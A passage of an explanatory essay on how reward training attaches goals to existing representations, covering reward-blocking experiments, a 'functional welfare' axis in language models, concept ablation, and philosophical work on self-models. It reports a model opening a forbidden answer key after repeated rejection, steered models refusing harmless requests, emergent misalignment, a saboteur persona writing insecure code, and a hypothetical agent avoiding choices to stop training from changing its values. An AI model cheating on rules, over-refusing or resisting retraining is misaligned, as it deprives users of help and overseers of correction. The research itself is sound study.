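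The first two steps would show whether earlier training blocks the value of rings or the feature that detects them. If both groups detect rings equally well but rings attract the two-goal agents less, the earlier training has blocked only the value. If the two-goal agents detect rings poorly, they never fully learned the feature. Psychologists have a similar disagreement about blocking in animals. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, animals learn little about the blocked cue because the earlier cue already predicts the outcome. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed instead that animals stop paying attention to redundant cues.

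A strong internal signal for crosses wouldn't show that the agent values crosses more. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks represent features they learned earlier more strongly, even when they compute the later ones equally well. Smaller edits were also enough to reverse a network's answer about a weakly represented feature, so the size of the edit needed isn't a good measure of what the agent values either. Researchers can avoid choosing an edit size by copying activations from real mazes, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese-seeking agent.

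The test also shouldn't depend on each latent variable having its own channel, because the key-collecting agent in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* used the same channels for all its targets.

Another control would help show whether an agent's existing concepts affect which goal it learns. In Brown and Young's design, the first stage teaches an agent both to detect red and to value it. Researchers could instead train a network to report where red objects are, without rewarding it for approaching them, and then train it to reach a red ring. Red would start with no value, so it couldn't block the ring as it does in the worked example. But the earlier training could still change the goal the agent learns. If it raised red's saliency from 0.5 to 1, red and the ring would share the target value equally, and the ring would get 2 instead of 3.2.

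## Whether reward creates new representations or uses existing ones

Language models learn to represent many things during pretraining, before they receive any reward. This allows something like the control proposed for the maze agents, because researchers can measure which features a model has before reward training and then check which of them affect its behaviour afterwards.

### Features that are easier to extract

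Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model, in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They gave the model prompts made from film reviews and used PPO to reward it for continuing in a positive tone if the prompt had a target feature, and in a negative tone if it didn't. A second network scored the tone.

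In one task, the prompt began with a mark out of ten, and the target feature was a mark above six. A spurious feature, the word "review" beside the mark, could appear only when the mark was high. A model could then earn full reward by responding to either the mark or the word. Prompts with a high mark and no "review", or a low mark and "review", show which one it learned. If it relies on the word, it writes in the wrong tone on both kinds of prompt and earns little reward.

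Cruz and colleagues used minimum description length to measure how easily the model could detect each feature before reward training. They trained a probe to detect the feature and counted the bits needed to communicate the correct answers with the probe's help. If the probe gives the correct answer a probability p, communicating it takes −log₂(p) bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.0145 bits at 99%.

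Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and a probe for one feature guesses on the first 100, then predicts the rest correctly with 99% confidence. The description length is 100 + 900 × 0.0145, or 113 bits. If a probe for a second feature guesses on the first 600 examples before reaching the same confidence, the length is 606 bits. The first feature is more extractable because its description is shorter.

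When the two features always occurred together in training, models earned more reward on prompts that separated them if the target was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature. When the target was harder to extract, models also needed to see the spurious feature alone in more of the training prompts before they learned to disregard it. The share needed was 1% for a task involving the words "film" and "movie", 5% for the task with marks, and 50% for a task that depended on counting spaces. The benefit the CoinRun agent got from 2% of levels may therefore depend as much on how easily that network detects coins as on coins in general.

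Models that learned to disregard the spurious feature didn't always learn the target feature. In most tasks with hard targets, extra evidence did not clearly improve performance on prompts that had only the target feature. In the space-counting task, reward also fell sharply on prompts that had both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to always write negatively. If the spurious feature appears alone in half the prompts, a negative tone is correct for three quarters of all prompts.

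The study suggests a way to measure John Wentworth's goal lengths in a real network, but it covers only single features of a prompt, such as a word or a number, not whole goals. Cruz and colleagues also compared features that differ in many ways besides extractability, and they discarded runs in which training failed to produce a good policy. Their result is a correlation across a small set of tasks, but it agrees with a 2021 study by Charles Lovering and colleagues, who found the same bias when fine-tuning language models on labelled examples instead of reward.

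A model might rely on an extractable feature because reward connects an existing representation to the model's behaviour, or because reward quickly builds a new representation from readily available information. Description length doesn't distinguish these two explanations, so researchers need to compare the model's internal representations before and after training with reward.

### Rewarding a model for moves without meaning

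Rewarding one narrow behaviour can have effects far outside the task, which is a reason to suspect that reward acts on something general. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a language model for its winnings in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. The model learned to betray its cooperative opponent. It then behaved more selfishly in other tests, including one in which a player divides money with someone who has no say in the split.

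Pretraining could explain this without any special role for reward, because people write about betrayal and selfishness together. It could also explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely. To study reward on its own, researchers need a task whose moves have no such associations in the pretraining text.

*How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) uses a maze made of emoji. The model reads the maze as text and moves up, down, left or right. In the basic version, the rewarded tile, called Gold, is a set square. The punished tile, Mold, is a card index, and the neutral tiles, Path, are receipts. David Africa, who released a replication, reports in *functional-wellbeing* that Gold is worth 20, Mold −10 and each step on the path −0.1.

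After training, Han and colleagues recorded the model's activations as it made moves that led to each kind of tile. They then calculated two vectors from the averages:

reward vector = Gold average − (Mold average + Path average) / 2

punishment vector = Mold average − (Gold average + Path average) / 2

The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. Africa gives the original result as a cosine of about −0.85, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles and −1 means exactly opposite directions.

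Some of that opposition comes from the formula, since each vector subtracts activations that the other adds. If the three averages were equally far apart, the cosine would be −0.5 even though the tiles would not lie on a common scale. Han and colleagues also tried subtracting only the Path average from each of the other two. Three equally distant averages would then give a cosine of +0.5, but the vectors still pointed in opposite directions. The neutral moves therefore lie roughly between the rewarded and punished ones, although Han and colleagues describe the arrangement as closer to a triangle than a straight line.

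In Africa's figures, the opposition develops during training in Qwen3-14B, where the cosine fell from +0.15 at step 100 to −0.86 at step 375. The smaller Qwen3-4B reached only −0.54, which is too close to −0.5 to add much evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, which didn't master the maze, the cosine was +0.09. That fits the idea that the opposition develops as a model learns to tell good moves from bad ones, but Llama is only one failed case and differs from the Qwen models in other ways.

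These figures are averages over the later layers. In the early layers, the cosine is strongly negative for every model, simply because Gold and Mold are different emoji.

### What the reward and punishment vectors do

The reward and punishment vectors might point in opposite directions only because they encode two kinds of tile, so Han and colleagues tested the vectors in settings unrelated to the maze.

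Reading each vector through the network's output layer shows which words it makes more likely. The punishment vector favoured words for failure and impossibility. It also pointed in a similar direction to the model's representations of unpleasant emotions, while the reward vector aligned with those of pleasant ones.

They then used both as steering vectors. Adding the punishment vector had four effects:

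- The model described itself in more negative terms.
- It became less certain of its answers.
- While reasoning, it kept abandoning its line of thought and starting again.
- It refused more requests, including harmless ones.

The reward vector had the opposite effects. Almost any large change to a network's activations can make it perform worse, but random damage wouldn't make a model more confident with one vector and less confident with the other.

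Han and colleagues also measured how active the vectors are without steering. On mathematics questions and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the reward vector was more active when the model answered correctly and the punishment vector when it answered incorrectly. The difference remained among answers the model gave with similar confidence, so the vectors don't just measure how sure the model is.

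Han and colleagues conclude that the two vectors form an axis that represents functional welfare, defined as how well or badly things are going for the system relative to its goals. They use "functional" to limit the claim to the representation and its effects, and do not claim that the model experiences anything.

### The same effects in models that never saw the maze

The ICML version of Han and colleagues' study, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, concludes that this axis already exists in the base model, before reward training. Han and colleagues took the vectors from a maze-trained model and added them to the original model, which had no maze training. The vectors still affected self-description, certainty, backtracking and refusal. They also distinguished right answers from wrong ones in the original model, and they had similar effects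 in models that had only been pretrained, with no training as assistants.

This is strong evidence that pretraining produced the mechanisms that respond to the axis. If maze training had produced them, the same vector would have had no meaningful effect on the original model.

However, when Han and colleagues applied their formulas to the original model's activations in the maze, the resulting vectors barely separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. The axis also didn't distinguish moves towards Gold from moves towards Mold in that model. So the original model had the axis and could presumably tell a set square from a card index, but only maze training connected the axis to these objects.

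Han and colleagues tried to choose neutral emoji, but the set square might still have had better associations than the card index. The effects persisted when they swapped the rewarded and punished emoji, so existing associations can't explain them. The results also held across model families and sizes, with different reinforcement learning algorithms, and whether training adjusted all the weights or only a small added set.

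Another control replaced reward with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate supplied examples, and most of the effects persisted. A numerical reward therefore isn't necessary to connect the maze to the axis, so the result is broader than the paper's title suggests. Any training that teaches a model which moves succeed may be enough, in which case the result is less about reward than about how a pretrained model learns to do well at a task.

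The trained model might still choose its moves without using the axis. Another part of the network might work out the route to the set square, while the axis only reflects whether things are going well. Activations would differ between good and bad moves in either case, and steering the model outside the maze doesn't show which explanation is right. A direct test would be to add the punishment vector as the model considers a move towards the set square and see whether it turns away.

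### A scale from bad to good is not a concept of the goal

In Steven Byrnes's example, a person who comes to love the moon has a concept of the moon and a value attached to it. The functional welfare axis resembles the value. Like the critic's estimate in PPO, it could indicate that a move is good without containing information about set squares.

The method also couldn't have found a representation of the target's location, because Han and colleagues averaged over moves towards Gold from many positions, which cancels out most of what is specific to any one position. Channel 55 in the cheese-seeking agent is nearly the reverse, since it tracks where the cheese is but doesn't clearly indicate that cheese is good.

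If reward had made the model value set squares themselves, it might describe them favorably or choose them in other settings. Han expected something like this and designed some of the sentiment questions to test for it. The results were unclear, and Han left them out of the paper. Han considers them a null result and doesn't think the model "likes" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, but adds that the team did not study this rigorously.

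A null result would be consistent with several accounts. Shard theory allows for a learned influence that is active only in the maze. The model may also have learned only that reaching the designated square counts as success in this game, much as a chess player can want to capture a queen without caring about queens. The result would make it less likely that reward gave the emoji a value that the model applies in every context.

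A devaluation test could help here. An experimenter could tell a language model, without further training, that the set square now carries a penalty. If the model's moves towards the set square then activated the punishment vector, the model would have to be connecting the emoji to the axis through the outcome it expects. If they still activated the reward vector, the connection would look more like a habit.

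Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, object to defining welfare as a representation of success. Even if we know that a model represents itself as failing, we can predict little about what it will do next, because it might cheat, give up or become hesitant. They would count a model as having low functional welfare only if its behaviour and internal states also resemble those that indicate low welfare in people or animals. On either definition, we can't tell from a reading on the axis what the model is aiming for.

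### Having the representation and acting on it

If pretraining supplies a representation of good and bad, later training may determine what depends on it. Jhaveri and colleagues describe an experiment by Cameron Berg and C. Kaiser that separates the effects of pretraining and later training. Berg and Kaiser added directions for good or bad to a model's activations and measured how much its later choices shifted. They used OLMo, a family of language models with published checkpoints from successive stages of training.

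The directions hardly changed across the pretrained model, the version trained on example answers and the version trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. But in the pretrained OLMo-2-32B, the model's choices barely depended on them. That dependence emerged during DPO, so in this case preference training gave an existing representation influence over the model's choices.

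This is close to what Turner predicted for the diamond-seeking robot, with a general sense of good and bad in place of the diamond. However, DPO isn't a policy gradient method. The developmental result also comes from only one model, and Berg and Kaiser found no robust effect of this kind in two of the seven models they tested.

In another study cited by Jhaveri and colleagues, M. Z. Abdullah and others looked at the part of a model's activations that it can put into words. The functional welfare axis already had a small but reliable share of that part before maze training, and training increased the share. So even when reward uses an existing representation, it can strengthen that representation as well as connect it to something new.

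Most evidence that these states affect behaviour comes from steering, which may push activations further than ordinary use does. Jhaveri and colleagues instead repeatedly told Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model, that its answers were wrong. Its activations moved towards the punishment end of a replicated welfare axis. The shift was largest when the rejected answers were to ordinary requests. After seven rejections, the model broke rules in 65% of test cases, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from the model opening a forbidden answer key.

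Even so, the axis may not have caused the rule-breaking. When the researchers steered the model towards desperation without rejecting its answers, rule-breaking fell by 4 percentage points, and steering in a random direction had about the same effect. The steering changes were small, so this is only weak evidence against a causal role. Gemma is also one of the two models in which Berg and Kaiser found no robust effect, so an effect may be harder to detect in it than in other models.

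### Blocking a concept during training

If training relies on a concept already in the network, blocking that concept should change what the network learns. Cruz and colleagues (2023) therefore suggested that developers could disrupt a pretrained model's representations of unwanted features. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing so during training.

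They first look for directions in the model's activations that correspond to concepts they don't want it to use, with the help of tools such as sparse autoencoders. During fine-tuning, they remove each of these directions from the activations:

new activations = activations − (activations · d) × d

Here d is a direction of length 1, and the dot product measures how far the activations extend along it. After fine-tuning, the researchers test the model without removing the concept. The concept is available again, but the model hasn't learned to rely on it for the new task.

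The diamond-seeking robot shows why this could work. In the earlier version with a diamond feature and a shiny feature, a single reward for approaching a diamond adds 0.5 to the weight of each active feature. The table gives the probability that the robot will then approach each stone, with both features available again.

| Feature blocked during the update | Diamond | Sapphire |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 62% |
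| Shiny | 62% | 50% |
| Diamond | 62% | 62% |

The reward is the same in all three rows. When "shiny" is blocked, the robot gains no new attraction to sapphires, which it never met in training. It also learns more slowly, because only one weight grew. When "diamond" is blocked, the robot learns only through "shiny", which is the wrong feature, and it can't tell diamonds from sapphires.

Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. One used training data that normally leads to emergent misalignment. Blocking the unwanted concepts reduced misaligned answers by a factor of ten without making the model worse at the training task. The other two used multiple-choice questions in which an unintended cue also picked out the right answers during training.

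This is better evidence than a comparison of activations before and after training. The researchers kept the data the same and changed only which concepts the model could use. The model then generalised differently, so at least some of its usual generalisation must have depended on those concepts. But they used supervised fine-tuning, so the result applies to reward training only if both kinds of training draw on existing concepts in a similar way. Most of the welfare effects also occur with supervised fine-tuning, which gives some reason to think the two are similar in this respect.

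*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, with parts of a sparse autoencoder's output blocked. Blocking units related to mortality made the model's predictions worse, while blocking the same number of units related to artefacts in the data made them better. Blocking alone can't explain both results, so the content of the blocked concepts must matter. This study also trained on labelled examples, and it measured the accuracy of the model's predictions, not its goals.

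The same procedure could show whether Han and colleagues' models need the functional welfare axis to learn the maze. Researchers would compare how quickly a model learns with the axis intact and with it removed throughout maze training. Slower learning without the axis would suggest that training normally uses it, provided that removing an equal number of unrelated directions slowed learning less. If the model learned just as fast, the axis might only register success, or the network might have a second representation of good and bad that the researchers missed, just as Mini and colleagues missed some of the ways the cheese-seeking agent tracked cheese.

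## Whether pursuing a goal requires a model of oneself

A language model with a functional welfare axis represents how well it is doing. The cheese-seeking agent has no obvious need for this kind of self-representation to reach the cheese. It has to find itself in the picture of the maze, but nobody has shown that it represents anything else about itself.

The term "self-model" can refer to at least four things:

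- a record of the agent's own position, such as which of the dots on a map is the one it moves
- a prediction of the agent's own future actions
- a representation of the agent's own goals, such as a person's knowledge that they want to be admired
- a concept of the kind of thing the agent is, such as a person, a robot or a language model

An argument that goal pursuit requires one of these needn't apply to the others.

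### Knowing which one you are

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack. Eventually he realised that he was that shopper, stopped, and rearranged the sack in his own cart. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but his behaviour changed only when he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess".

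Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who says them, where and when. Perry argues that no other way of referring to him could replace "I" in the explanation of why he looked in his own cart. The belief that John Perry was making a mess explains it only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had thought he was Charles de Gaulle, a belief that de Gaulle was making a mess would have explained it just as well.

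Perry gives two similar examples. A professor knows that a meeting starts at noon, but stays in his office until he comes to believe that it starts now. The author of a hiking guide knows the best way out of the wilderness from Gilmore Lake, but he is lost and doesn't move until he recognises the lake in front of him as Gilmore Lake.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. They know that one god lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to themselves the property of living in a world where it does. A god who believes that he lives on the tallest mountain ascribes to himself a property that the other god lacks.

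The same problem can arise for machines. Suppose two robots run the same policy, and there is a charger midway between them. Each robot's only input is the picture from a single camera on the ceiling. The robot on the left has to drive right, and the robot on the right has to drive left. If the policy drives right with probability p, and the robots choose independently, the chance that both go the correct way is

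p × (1 − p)

This is never more than 25%, however detailed the picture is, because the picture shows where both robots are but not which one the policy controls.

A robot that remembers its last action could find out which of the two robots it is by moving at random until they move differently, then checking which one took the action it remembers. Lewis discusses a similar case from Perry. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in a library, where he reads his own biography and a detailed account of the building. He can't learn from the books alone that he is Lingens, so he has to combine what he reads with what he perceives.

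An agent that sees itself from outside therefore needs some way to pick itself out. This is a good argument that such an agent needs to track its position, but it doesn't show that it needs to know its goals or what kind of thing it is.

### Acting without a thought about oneself

Now suppose each robot has a camera on its front instead. The rule "turn until the charger is straight ahead, then drive forwards" takes both robots to the charger, and neither has to represent itself. Each camera shows only what is in front of its own robot, so the rule doesn't need to specify which robot it applies to.

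Perry (2022) argues in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that sight informs an animal about the objects around it, and that the animal doesn't need an "indexical idea" to mark whose surroundings they are. When a waiter puts a beer in front of Perry, he reaches for it and drinks, and the same movement would work for anyone else with a beer in front of them. Perry calls such movements efficient, because a single design lets millions of creatures act in different places. Policies can be efficient in the same way, because one set of weights can control many robots as long as each robot's input shows its own surroundings and its output moves its own wheels.

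Perry says many critics misunderstood his 1979 paper. He says he meant that "now" is essential for explaining to someone else why a colleague suddenly leaves for a meeting, not that the colleague needs a mental version of the word to go. The paper's wording does invite the stronger reading, since it says that beliefs about where, when and who one is seem "essentially indexical". But its examples all involve people who have impersonal information, such as a timetable or a guidebook, and have to apply it to their own situation. A creature that only gets information about its own surroundings doesn't have to do this.

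Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, argue that agents can act on impersonal beliefs without any first-person thought. In their example, François believes that someone is about to shoot François, wants this not to happen, and believes that François will be safe if he ducks under the table, so he ducks. Cappelen and Dever consider this explanation complete without the belief "I am François".

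*The Inessential Indexical*, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, argues that Perry's cases show only that we can't swap indexicals for other terms in explanations of action. Ordinary names have this problem too. Wanting to meet Mark Twain doesn't explain why someone visits Samuel Clemens unless they know that the two are the same man.

Cappelen and Dever describe one way François's action could happen. Each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform and constantly compares its intentions with this inventory. The intention that François duck matches an action François can perform, so he ducks. If he intends that someone else duck, he finds no match and nothing happens. They offer this as a proof of concept, not as a theory of how people act. In another example, a chief executive has assistants who monitor his brain and bring him a beer whenever he wants one, so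 he doesn't need to know where he or the beer is.

In these examples, the inventory or the assistants take the place of a belief about oneself. That is enough for Cappelen and Dever, who only need to show that such a belief isn't strictly necessary. But the information about which body to move still has to come from somewhere, and in a robot, the wiring between the policy and the wheels supplies part of it. The robots under the ceiling camera have this wiring and still fail, because their input doesn't show which way the charger is from their own position.

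Cappelen and Dever also give an example that closely resembles reward training. Semiramis, a demigod, can make a beer appear on the table just by intending it, but she can't make a biscuit appear on the sideboard. She gets an electric shock whenever she forms an intention involving biscuits, and she gets ambrosia whenever she forms one involving beer. Eventually she intends only what she can bring about, although she has no beliefs about the limits of her powers. Reward can similarly fit a policy to an agent's abilities without giving the agent a representation of them. For instance, the policy with two numbers contains nothing about the agent, but training can still make the agent reliably go left.

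Cappelen and Dever's *Understanding 'I'* reviews a book in which the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez tries to repair the argument for essential indexicals. Bermúdez relies on the premise that someone with all of François's impersonal beliefs and desires still won't duck if he believes he isn't François. That is plausible, but only someone who already has a concept of himself can believe he isn't François. The premise therefore shows that a mistaken self-model can prevent an action, but not that an agent needs a self-model to act.

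Time is a harder case for Cappelen and Dever. Fixed connections can ensure that the professor's intentions always move his own legs, but they can't indicate when it is noon, so he needs some information about the present moment. An alarm that gets him out of his chair would be enough, but he wouldn't need a concept of himself as someone who exists at that moment.

### Plans that depend on later choices

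The value of an action often depends on what the agent does next. Walking to the station is pointless for someone who won't get on the train. An agent that makes long plans therefore seems to need to predict its own behaviour.

Udell's drinker, who alternates between avoiding the bar and bingeing, shows why such predictions can matter. Suppose an evening at the bar is worth 1 to the drinker if they stay sober and −5 if they drink, while an evening at home is worth 0. If the drinker expects to drink with probability q, going to the bar is worth

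(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−5) = 1 − 6q

They should go only if q is below about 17%. If they assumed they would make the best choice once there, they would go every time, no matter how often they had ended up drinking.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that researchers use as a standard of ideal decision-making, does assume that it will make the best choices later. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those that fit its experience, and searches through all its possible future actions. No real computer could run it. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, designed an alternative called Self-AIXI, which learns about its environment in the same way but replaces the search with predictions of its own behaviour:

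1. It keeps a weighted list of policies that it might be following.
2. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get if it took that action and then behaved as the weighted policies predict.
3. It takes the action with the highest estimate.
4. It gives more weight to the policies that had predicted this action well.

Suppose Self-AIXI gives two policies equal weight, and one assigns a probability of 90% to the chosen action while the other assigns 30%. The average prediction is 60%, so the first policy's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75, and the second's falls to 0.25.

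This process can gradually improve the agent's behaviour. At each step, the agent picks an action whose estimated value is at least as high as that of behaving as predicted. It then learns to predict this improved behaviour, which makes its later estimates better. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's. They also tested practical approximations of both agents in five environments. The self-predicting version did better in three and equally well in the other two.

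Self-AIXI shows that predicting one's own actions can replace a great deal of planning, but not that pursuing a goal requires such predictions. AIXI, the standard that Self-AIXI converges to, has no separate model of its own behaviour. Catt and colleagues also compare Self-AIXI with DQN, a practical method that uses neither planning nor a model of the environment. DQN learns to estimate the total future reward from each action. These estimates depend on the agent's later actions, but the network can learn them from experience without representing any particular later action.

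A planner does represent its later actions in a weaker sense, because a plan is also a forecast of what the agent will do. In the Sokoban agent, the channels that record where it will push the boxes contain such a forecast. An agent that plans several moves ahead probably can't avoid making one. But it doesn't need a model of itself as something that might depart from its plan, unless it often does so, as the drinker does.

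Self-prediction can also make an agent less likely to achieve its goal. Someone who would stay sober at the bar might stay at home because they wrongly expect to drink. Staying there gives them no evidence about how they would behave at the bar, so they may never correct the mistake. Catt and colleagues exclude such cases from their proof by assuming that the agent's expected shortfall from ideal performance isn't much larger after actions it avoids than after those it takes. They conjecture that this holds except in some exotic cases. They also assume that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those the agent considers, and leave it to later work to find realistic sets of policies for which this is true.

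### A self-model that researchers had to train in

In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) gave reinforcement learning agents a self-model so that people could find out why the agents acted as they did. The agents moved around a virtual building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contained a duck tagged with one of four nonsense words. An agent was told to find the duck with a certain tag and was rewarded if it touched the right one. It then returned to the central room for a new instruction. Each time, there was a 10% chance that the tags were shuffled among the ducks. The agent could read a tag only by entering the room and looking at the duck, so to do well it had to remember which tag was where.

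Roy and colleagues trained a part of each network, called a decoder, to report from the agent's memory which room each tag was in. They compared three arrangements:

- The decoder produced the report, but the agent didn't receive it.
- The agent received the report as an additional input at the next step.
- The agent received the report, and training included cases in which its memory went back to its state at the start of the episode.

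They call the last arrangement causal self-talk. Because of the memory resets, the report had to contain information that the agent had lost, so the agent had a reason to use the report.

To test whether the agents relied on their reports, the researchers inserted a false report that placed the requested tag in a random room. Agents trained with causal self-talk went to that room much more often than the others. Agents that received the report without any memory resets in training followed it barely more often than chance. Yet unaltered reports matched the agents' behaviour about equally well in all three arrangements. A report, like a probe, can therefore predict what an agent will do without affecting what it does.

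All the agents earned similarly high rewards, including those that ignored reports about their own beliefs, so finding the ducks didn't require the self-model. The self-model was still useful to the researchers, who could read an agent's beliefs and guide the agent by inserting correct information about the tags. They had to reset the agent's memory whenever they inserted a report, which would be impractical in a more complex task where the report left out something the agent needed to remember.

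This self-model describes the agent's beliefs about the ducks, so it falls outside the four kinds listed above, which cover the agent's position, future actions, goals and nature. Roy and colleagues trained it on the true locations of the tags, so its connection to the agent's beliefs is indirect. They suggest that the method could be extended to goals and plans. They designed the task to be easy to learn, and they didn't look for other self-models the agents might have developed on their own. The result is good evidence that an agent can pursue a goal without consulting a report of its own beliefs, but it provides little evidence about harder tasks or other kinds of self-model.

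The agents probably ignored the report at first because they already had access to their memory and gained little from a description of what was in it. The report became useful when they lost that access.

### Inferring goals from habits

A similar lack of access is central to *Value Formation*, a forum essay by Thane Ruthenis about how an agent's habits might turn into explicit goals. Ruthenis starts with an agent that has a good world model and a collection of heuristics. Each heuristic takes some part of the world model as input and outputs recommended actions. For a chess heuristic, the input is only the current game and the output is a recommended move.

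Ruthenis supposes that the environment is too complex for heuristics alone, so training also builds a general search process, the kind Wentworth proposes to retarget. Each target specifies the values that some features of the world model should have.

An agent's search needs targets. Ruthenis argues that training won't simply make reward the target, even if the agent has a concept of reward. The agent's heuristics contain a lot of knowledge about how to act that isn't in its world model. A search that ignored them would lose this knowledge and perform worse, and training tends to select against changes that immediately worsen performance.

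Training could instead make each heuristic readable to the search process, but Ruthenis expects this to take many steps for every heuristic. It would plausibly be faster to make the search process better at inferring what the heuristics do. The search process could track when each heuristic is active and which ones suppress each other, and could simulate situations to see how the heuristics would respond. It would then add the inferred goals to the world model for use in planning.

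If the cheese-seeking agent had such a search process, the process might discover, by trying out imaginary mazes, that one habit takes the agent to nearby cheese and another takes it to the top-right corner. If it represented "get cheese" as a goal, it could look for ways to get cheese that the original habit doesn't cover, such as opening a locked door. Ruthenis expects the search process to infer the outcome that a heuristic is directed at, which may be only a stand-in for reward. A chess heuristic would thus give the agent the goal of winning at chess, even if training rewarded the agent for something else that it achieved by winning.

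The inference is likely to work best if each heuristic is built around a concept, as Ruthenis assumes. The agents that chased yellow suggest how it could go wrong. Suppose such an agent responds only to a strong signal in the green channel, but its search process describes objects by colour and shape. The resulting self-model might be that the agent likes yellow things, or that it likes lines. If the agent then planned to get those things, its goal would change because the self-model was inaccurate.

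Ruthenis gives a plausible reason why a complex agent would benefit from representing its own goals, but the essay's account suggests that an agent can pursue an explicit goal without doing so. Before the search process has a model of the heuristics, they control it by giving it targets, steering it away from certain plans and overriding some of its recommendations. A search process that receives the target "get away from the predator" from a heuristic is already choosing actions by their predicted results, even though it doesn't represent why it has that target. On this account, modelling its own habits helps an agent pursue the same goals across many situations and combine them into long-term plans, which is closer to Ngo and colleagues' requirement that an agent pursue an outcome consistently.

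Ruthenis calls the model a toy and doesn't test it on a trained network. The model depends heavily on the claim that the search process can't read the heuristics directly. In the Sokoban agent, the channels that store the plan also take part in the search, so no separate process has to infer what they are for. But that agent has only one task, and Ruthenis's argument concerns agents with many habits that face new situations.

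### Having a self to maintain

A broader argument for self-models comes from biology and economics. Bacteria regulate the concentration of ions inside them while their surroundings change, and they can do this only by keeping themselves distinct from those surroundings. Thinking also uses resources, and an agent can't sensibly decide how much to think unless the resources it uses and the benefits it gains are its own. On this view, an agent that has to survive in a changing or hostile world must actively maintain a self.

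The argument does not show that an agent must represent itself in order to maintain itself. A bacterium, which has no nervous system, can respond to a change in its ion concentrations without any concept of a bacterium. A thermostat could likewise keep its own circuits at a safe temperature without representing them as its own. Agents may well need to keep certain internal conditions stable, but to do this they only need to detect and correct changes in those conditions.

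Hostile opponents seem to give an agent a better reason to model itself, because they can exploit moves they can predict. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper will win 50% of the games and lose 25%. The agent could defend itself by noticing that it favors rock. But a policy that plays each move a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, and it consists of three equal preferences with no representation of the agent. An agent could use a self-model to find this policy, but reward training might find it without one.

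A self-model is more likely to be useful when an agent's body or abilities change after training. If a robot damages a wheel and starts to veer left, a model of its own movements could let it plan a new route without retraining. It may not need such a model for a simple goal like reaching a charger, since it could still get there by repeatedly turning back towards the charger, although this might take longer.

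None of these arguments shows that an agent needs a concept of what kind of thing it is. It needs one only if its goal, or its way of achieving the goal, depends on what kind of thing it is. Turner's diamond-seeking robot could walk up to diamonds without knowing that it is a robot or that anyone is training it. But to avoid sapphires just to keep training from changing its values, it would have to recognise that it is the system being trained.

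## How a language model's idea of what it is shapes what it pursues

Turner's robot would have to work out that it is a system in training. A language model starts with more relevant information, because its pretraining text includes research papers about AI, chatbot transcripts and plots of films in which a computer turns against the crew. When developers tell the model that it is an AI assistant, they connect it to what it has learned about AI assistants from that text. Some researchers think this connection largely determines what the model then pursues. If they are right, the model's goals depend on a specific kind of self-model, its concept of what kind of thing it is.

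### Selecting a character

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a detailed version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). The paper starts from the fact that predicting text well requires a model to represent what people believe and want. In one example, a pretrained model completes a story about Linda, who asks a former colleague for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. He gives her a lukewarm one. The paper calls the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way "personas".

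Post-training (all training after pretraining) then refines one persona, the Assistant. The model writes the Assistant's side of each conversation. On this view, the system's goals belong to the Assistant, just as the colleague's ambition belongs to him and not to the program that writes the story.

The theory also predicts how training will generalise. When training makes an answer more likely, we expect the Assistant to become more like the sort of character who would give it. Suppose a model is 98% confident that the Assistant is a careful professional, and gives 1% each to a careless programmer and a saboteur. Unasked, these characters would write code with a security hole 1%, 30% and 90% of the time, respectively. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching rate, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

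| Character | At the start | After one insecure answer | After two | After two that the user requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful professional | 98% | 45% | 1% | 98% |
| Careless programmer | 1% | 14% | 10% | 1% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 41% | 89% | 1% |

If all three characters are equally willing to write insecure code on request, as in the last column, the code isn't evidence of which one wrote it. This is how the theory explains why inoculation prompting works. Developers keep the bad examples but change the prompts to ask for them, and the resulting model doesn't become broadly misaligned.

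Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates probabilities like these, because post-trained models contain some new features. In one study they cite, new features made up less than 1% of the total.

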